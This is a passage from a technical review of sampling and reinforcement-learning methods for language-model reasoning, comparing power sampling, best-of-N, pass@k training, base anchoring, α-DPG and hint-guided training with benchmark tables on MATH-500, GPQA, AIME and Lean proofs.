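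They found a similar problem in Power-SMC, a sampler that grows many drafts in parallel and periodically copies the ones with the highest weights. Within 64 tokens, the weight had concentrated on about eight of the 64 drafts. By the end, all the drafts shared just six distinct beginnings. Ji and colleagues' estimate has a related weakness, because the likeliest sampled continuation dominates the average.

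If these samplers work by keeping likely drafts, a simpler method should work as well. Talwar and colleagues drew 16 low-temperature responses and submitted the one with the highest average log-probability per token. In a second version, they kept the four most likely drafts after every 64 tokens and copied them to bring the group back to 16. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
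|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Best of 16 | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best of 16 with copying | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |

The version with copying recovered 80% to 100% of Power-SMC's gain over low temperature. Plain best-of-16 recovered about half of that gain for Qwen2.5-7B and Phi, and all of it for the Instruct model. On GPQA, the set of science questions, all three models did worse with copying than with low temperature alone.

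This experiment did not include Karan and Du's sampler. Zhou and colleagues found a clearer advantage for their own sampler, even though they gave best-of-N at least as many tokens. Their sampler beat best-of-N with ordinary samples in all six comparisons, and with low-temperature samples in five. Choosing likely responses seems to explain much of the benefit of power sampling, but where a sampler rewrites its drafts can also matter.

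Talwar and colleagues also trained models to match the power distribution more closely. A reward of β(α − 1) log p(x) turns the exponential tilt, p(x) exp(reward/β), into p(x)^α, so the power distribution is the optimum of ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this training gave the best results of any method, 78.4% on MATH-500 and 41.0% on GPQA. Phi did worse on MATH-500 with this training than with Power-SMC, and the Qwen base model collapsed into very short responses.

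### Rewarding likelihood instead of correctness

Mittal and colleagues made a fuller comparison by training the same models towards four different objectives:

| Objective | Reward | KL penalty towards | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Correct answer | None | Any responses with the highest reward |
| Tilted sampling | Correct answer | Power distribution | p(x)^α exp(reward/β), rescaled |
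| Distribution sharpening | log p(x) | None | The single likeliest response |
| Tempered sampling | None | Power distribution | p(x)^α, rescaled |

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct were trained for 500 steps on MATH problems, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,000 steps on harder ones. The scores below are for a single attempt.

| Method | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5, MATH-500 | Qwen3, AIME 2024 |
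|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.2 | 58.3 | 29.5 |
| Power sampling, α = 4 | 46.3 | 65.8 | 27.6 |
| Distribution sharpening, best checkpoint | 40.9 | 63.5 | 35.4 |
| Distribution sharpening, end of training | 1.9 | 19.6 | 12.0 |
| Tempered sampling, α = 4, end of training | 9.2 | 19.8 | 23.0 |
| Task reward, end of training | 51.5 | 66.9 | 40.9 |

Rewarding likelihood improved the models at first but later ruined them, while rewarding correct answers brought larger, lasting gains. In tilted sampling, giving the task reward more weight relative to the KL penalty generally improved accuracy and made training more stable. Adding a little sharpening to a strong task reward made little difference.

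However, training on the task reward did not always give the highest score. On Minerva, Qwen2.5 scored 30.7% with power sampling and 27.2% after training on the task reward. On MATH-500, the same model scored 69.2% with beam search, which keeps a few of the most likely partial responses during generation. This was also higher than the trained version's score.

The collapse happens because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Each of these is at most 1, so adding a token never raises the total. Suppose a sound derivation has 200 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each, and a bare guess has five tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The guess is about 900 times as likely as the derivation, even though each of its tokens is far less likely. A base model may still write derivations most of the time, because they can be worded in so many ways. Raising each response's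 probability to the power 4 removes that advantage, since the guess becomes over 600 billion times as likely as any particular derivation.

Mittal and colleagues confirmed that length was the main cause. When they scored every response over the same fixed number of tokens, ignoring where it ended, Qwen2.5 finished training at 60.0% on MATH-500 instead of 19.6%, and Llama at 44.5% instead of 1.9%. The likelihood reward kept rising while accuracy fell, so poor optimisation was not the problem. The samplers may avoid this collapse because they stop well short of their target. Karan and Du's sampler, for example, produced slightly longer responses on MATH-500 than the base model did.

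### What likelihood has to get right

Even without the effect of length, choosing by likelihood works only if the model's likeliest responses tend to be correct. It can fail even when the right answer has a high total probability. Suppose a model can word the right answer in six ways, each with probability 0.10, and has one wrong response with probability 0.40. Ordinary sampling is right 60% of the time, and a majority vote over enough samples would almost always be right. Under the power distribution with α = 4, the right answer's total probability falls to 2.3%. Zhang and colleagues cite a study from August 2026 showing that sharpening can lower the accuracy of a majority vote.

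On the benchmarks in these studies, likelihood tracked correctness well enough to help in many cases, particularly on MATH-500 and HumanEval. Results on AIME and GPQA were less consistent. Even in familiar mathematics, a model's most likely answer can be wrong, as it was for the trained models on Yang's locked problems.

None of these studies used tasks chosen to be unfamiliar to the base model. Karan and Du call HumanEval and GPQA out-of-domain because GRPO training did not include them, but programming and science are common subjects in pretraining data. The AIME 2026 problems were new, but they came from a familiar kind of contest. We can therefore only infer how power sampling would perform on tasks with unusual rules.

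Choosing responses by a base model's own likelihood will probably favor wrong answers on some unfamiliar tasks. The model's probabilities reflect the text it learned from, so a common pattern can score higher than the unusual rule that a new puzzle needs. In an obscure programming language, for instance, the model might assign a higher probability to code that follows Python's conventions than to code that runs.

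Suppose the model proposes the right rule with probability 0.05 and a familiar wrong rule with probability 0.20, and spreads the rest thinly over many other candidates. Setting α = 4 makes the wrong rule 256 times as likely as the right one, up from four times, so finding the right rule takes about 257 responses on average instead of 20. Rewarding correctness through the exponential tilt with β = 0.25 would instead make the right rule about 14 times as likely as the wrong one, but this requires a way to check the answer to that puzzle.

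On a puzzle like this, a user with a reliable check would do better to apply it to ordinary samples. Power sampling doesn't change the model's weights, so without the sharpening, the right rule in this example still turns up about once in 20 responses.

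## Training a model to keep rare solutions

Power sampling keeps the base model's rare solutions, but each response takes several times as much computation. Several research groups have instead changed RLVR so that a model improves on single attempts without losing as many rare solutions.

Ordinary RLVR maximises the average reward of a single response, which is the right goal if users take the first response they get. Users who draw many responses and can check them reliably need only one to be correct. For example, a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and its score stays at 50% however many attempts it gets. A model with a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt has a pass@1 of 10%, but with 50 attempts per problem it can be expected to solve more than 99% of them.

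### Rewarding one success in k attempts

Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, discuss a direct remedy, which is to train on pass@k itself. For one problem with success rate p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The chain rule gives its gradient, the direction in which the weights must move to raise it:

gradient of pass@k = k(1 − p)^(k − 1) × gradient of p

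Since p is the problem's pass@1, the gradients of pass@1 and pass@k point the same way and differ only in size. The factor (1 − p)^(k − 1) is the chance that the other k − 1 attempts all fail, the only case where one attempt's success changes the pass@k result.

At k = 8, the multiplier is 8 × 0.99^7 = 7.46 for a problem with p = 0.01 and 8 × 0.5^7 = 0.0625 for one with p = 0.5. The multiplier for the harder problem is 119 times as large.

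The gradient of p is usually smaller for hard problems, which offsets part of this. The gradient equals p(1 − p) times the difference between two average directions, one that makes correct responses more likely and one that makes wrong responses more likely. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which replaces p(1 − p) with its square root. The table shows the total weight on the difference between the two directions.

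| Training objective | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | Problem with more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.0099 | 0.25 | Easier, by a factor of 25 |
| GRPO | 0.099 | 0.5 | Easier, by a factor of 5 |
| Pass@8 | 0.074 | 0.016 | Harder, by a factor of 5 |

These weights are averages over many groups of responses. At p = 0.01, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success, so they provide no signal and a weight of 7.46 has no effect on them. Training on pass@8 makes the other 8% of groups count for more, but it doesn't make successes more frequent. At p = 0.0001, only about one group in 1,250 contains a success. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about pass@k rewards in general.

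Some tasks have graded rewards, such as the share of software tests that a program passes. The equivalent objective there is max@k, the expected best reward among k responses. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced a way to train for both objectives, and Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, refined it. They give each response the advantage

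average best reward in sets of k that include it − average best reward in sets of k that leave it out

In a group of eight with k = 2, a lone correct response gets an advantage of 1, the same as in training for single attempts. If four of the eight are correct, each correct response gets 0.29, compared with 0.57 in single-attempt training, because the other response in its pair would often have succeeded anyway. The earlier method never gave a negative advantage, so it did not directly lower the probability of wrong responses.

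With k = 2 in training, the refined method raised pass@256 by 5.2% over the earlier method for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and by 2.4% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, averaged over five mathematics tests. It also did better than GRPO at moderate and large k, but GRPO remained competitive at very small k. The method needs no extra responses. For language models, Takashiro and colleagues tested it only on mathematics.

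### Why pass@1 can fall

Training on pass@k can lower pass@1, even though the gradients of the two objectives point in the same direction for each individual problem. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflict to the model parameters that all problems share. Pass@k training gives most of its weight to hard problems, and an update that improves performance on those may reduce it on easier ones.

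For example, suppose half the problems have a success rate of 0.5 and the other half have a rate of 0.01. An update raises the rate on the hard problems to 0.02 and lowers it on the easy problems to 0.47. Pass@8 rises from 0.537 to 0.572, because eight attempts still almost always solve the easy problems, but pass@1 falls from 0.255 to 0.245.

Barakat and colleagues point out that many applications cannot afford several attempts or lack a reliable verifier for every request.

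### Anchoring hard problems to the base model

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) proposes applying the reward only to problems the base model solves often enough. It focuses on boundary problems, which the base model solves in roughly 0.2% to 10% of attempts. Repeated sampling helps most on these problems because the base model can solve them but usually fails on a single attempt.

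According to Zhou, training loses rare solutions because it produces too little evidence that they work. Updates on easier problems can make a rare correct approach so unlikely that the model stops sampling it before training has reinforced it enough.

The remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, works as follows:

1. Draw eight responses to each training problem from the frozen base model.
2. If at least one is correct, train on the problem with ordinary GRPO.
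3. If none is correct, ignore the reward and apply only a KL penalty that keeps the model's responses to this problem close to the base model's.
4. Repeat the draw every 100 steps.

This test is noisy. A problem with a base success rate of 5% passes it only 34% of the time. In the main setting, the rule anchored about 70% of the problems. The rule also has to act early, because it measures the penalty on the current model's responses, and the penalty can't bring back an approach that has disappeared from them.

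Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B for 1,000 steps with three random seeds and tested it on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems. The trained models' scores are averages over the seeds.

| Model | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) | Pass@64 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2 | 39.2 | 57.8 | 69.1 |
| GRPO | 25.1 | 49.6 | 60.8 | 68.3 |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0 | 58.0 | 67.9 | 73.0 |

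Anchoring achieved higher pass@1 and pass@256 than GRPO with every seed. The extra samples from the base model added 1.0% to the number of responses, though computing the penalty also requires running the base model on the responses to anchored problems.

Simpler changes, each tested in a single run, recovered part of the loss. Stopping GRPO at step 300 gave a pass@256 of 70.2% without lowering pass@1. Leaving the anchored problems out of training raised pass@1 from 25.0% to 26.7% and pass@256 from 68.4% to 70.5%, so part of the benefit of anchoring may come from not training on problems with so few successes. Applying a KL penalty to every problem raised pass@256 to 70.3% but lowered pass@1 to 23.8%.

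These results need independent confirmation, because some of the figures are hard to explain. Zhou reports that, on a set of 3,000 problems, GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary problems that the base model had solved, but only 201 problems of all kinds. The two counts cannot both be right if they cover the same set. On two tests, one of Zhou's GRPO runs also has exactly the same pass@1 and pass@256 scores that Yue and colleagues published for their GRPO run at step 150. Yet Zhou trained for 1,000 steps and describes the scores as direct measurements.

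The study tested only one model family, and only on mathematics. Anchoring also cannot add solutions that the base model lacks. On problems that the base model could barely solve, both trained versions found almost no correct solutions.

### Choosing between coverage and precision

*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) starts by defining the target distribution as the base distribution with the wrong responses removed. The exponential tilt approaches this target as β shrinks. A real model can only approximate it, because the model uses the same weights for thousands of problems. The paper's method, α-DPG, uses a number α between 0 and 1 to set which errors matter most.

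As α approaches 1, the measure of error approaches KL(model, target), which heavily penalises wrong responses but hardly penalises a model for dropping some correct ones. As α approaches 0, the measure approaches KL(target, model), which becomes large if the model makes any of the target's correct responses very unlikely.

Suppose there are two correct responses and one wrong one, so the target gives each correct response a probability of 0.5. The researchers compare the divergence of a broad model with that of a concentrated one, where lower is better.

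| Model | First correct response | Wrong response | Second correct response | Divergence, α → 0 | Divergence, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 3.47 |
| Concentrated | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 1.33 |

During training, a correct response earns

(target probability / current probability)^(1 − α)

up to a cap, and a wrong response earns zero. Suppose one correct proof has fallen to a tenth of its target probability and another has risen to ten times its own. At α = 0.25, the first earns 5.6 and the second 0.18, so training pushes the rare proof back up. At α = 0.999, both earn about 1, as in ordinary RLVR. A group with no correct response still provides no signal.

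Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on proofs in Lean, a language whose checker verifies every step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on about 10,000 problems and held out 200 from the same dataset.

| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3 | 86.5 |
| GRPO | 70.0 | 81.0 |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7 | 87.0 |
| Pass@k training | 55.9 | 87.5 |
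| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0 | 88.5 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0 | 86.0 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7 | 81.5 |

At α = 0.25, both measures improved over the base model, but pass@1 remained 8 points below GRPO's. At α = 0.999, the results were close to GRPO's. Developers therefore still face a tradeoff between single-attempt accuracy and coverage, but they can adjust the balance by changing α.

The differences in coverage are small. Each theorem counts for half a percentage point, so α = 0.25 covers only four more theorems than the base model and two more than pass@k training. The pass@k run also used a lower learning rate and fewer problems per step, so the objective may not explain its low pass@1.

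GRPO's loss of 11 theorems is consistent with a clear drop in the variety of its proofs. For one theorem, all 16 of its sampled proofs were identical. Trained models that used a wider range of lemmas generally had a higher pass@256 and a lower pass@1.

The method uses as many responses per step as GRPO, but it also needs the base model's probability for each one. Without the cap, training is unstable at low α. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence from other tasks or larger models.

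### Supplying strategies during training

None of these methods helps when every sampled response fails. *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) adds short hints to the training prompts, such as "Generating functions" or "Pythagorean theorem", to make rare approaches appear more often. A small language model writes two hints per problem. About half the responses are generated with one of the hints, and the rest without any.

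Suppose a model uses an approach in 1% of its responses, and a hint raises this to 20%. Without the hint, a group of eight responses has a 7.7% chance of including the approach at least once. If the model gets the hint for two of the eight, the chance rises to about 40%.

Users will not supply these hints, so the model has to learn to use the approaches without them. An extra training term makes successful responses generated with hints more likely, and failed ones less likely, when the model is given only the original problem.

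Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct and averaged its pass@1 over five mathematics tests.

| Training | Responses per problem | Pass@1 (%) | Training compute (10^18 operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.2 | – |
| GRPO | 8 | 45.4 | 0.34 |
| GRPO | 32 | 48.7 | 1.42 |
| GRPO | 64 | 45.1 | 2.79 |
| With hints | 8 | 48.9 | 0.49 |

Training with hints and eight responses per problem matched GRPO with 32 responses, using about a third of the compute. The extra training term increased compute by 44% relative to GRPO with eight responses. On AIME, the model trained with hints had a higher pass@k than the eight-response GRPO model at every k tested, but this comparison does not show whether it kept the base model's coverage.

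The hints did not work by giving away solutions. The model that wrote them failed all 16 attempts at about a third of the training problems sampled. Variety also seems to matter more than finding the best hint. Randomly chosen hints led to an average pass@1 of 59.8% on four of the tests, compared with 55.2% for the hints that had helped most in a preliminary test.

Hints were more effective than more explicit help. *POPE* (2026) trains a model on hard problems by supplying part of a known solution. Lee and colleagues tried a simplified version of this method with five lengths of supplied text. Even with the best length for each AIME set, this version averaged 41.5%, compared with 43.8% for hints.

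The hints also helped in programming, where pass@1 reached 33.5%, compared with 31.7% for the best GRPO run. The model had trained on programming problems, so the result is not evidence of transfer to an unfamiliar domain.

For tasks that take a series of actions, Szot and colleagues have the model first write its own strategy at a high temperature, then act at a lower one. Raising the temperature of the actions often adds useless variety, such as tapping different points on the same button. They also include an earlier failed strategy in some training prompts, and ask the model to criticise it and try something different.

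In a programming environment, the base model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. The strategy-trained model reached a pass@1 of 73% on the same problems, compared with 64% for the best competing method. Coverage can't be lower than pass@1, so the strategy-trained model must have solved some problems that the base model missed in all 2,048 attempts. Training therefore improved both single-attempt accuracy and coverage, though on problems the model had practised.

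Szot and colleagues also ran tests in unfamiliar settings, including phone apps and houses that were not in the training tasks, and report that the gains carried over. But a robot that has learned to put apples in a fridge can use much the same strategy in another house. To find out whether the method preserves rare strategies, researchers would need tasks on which the usual ones fail.
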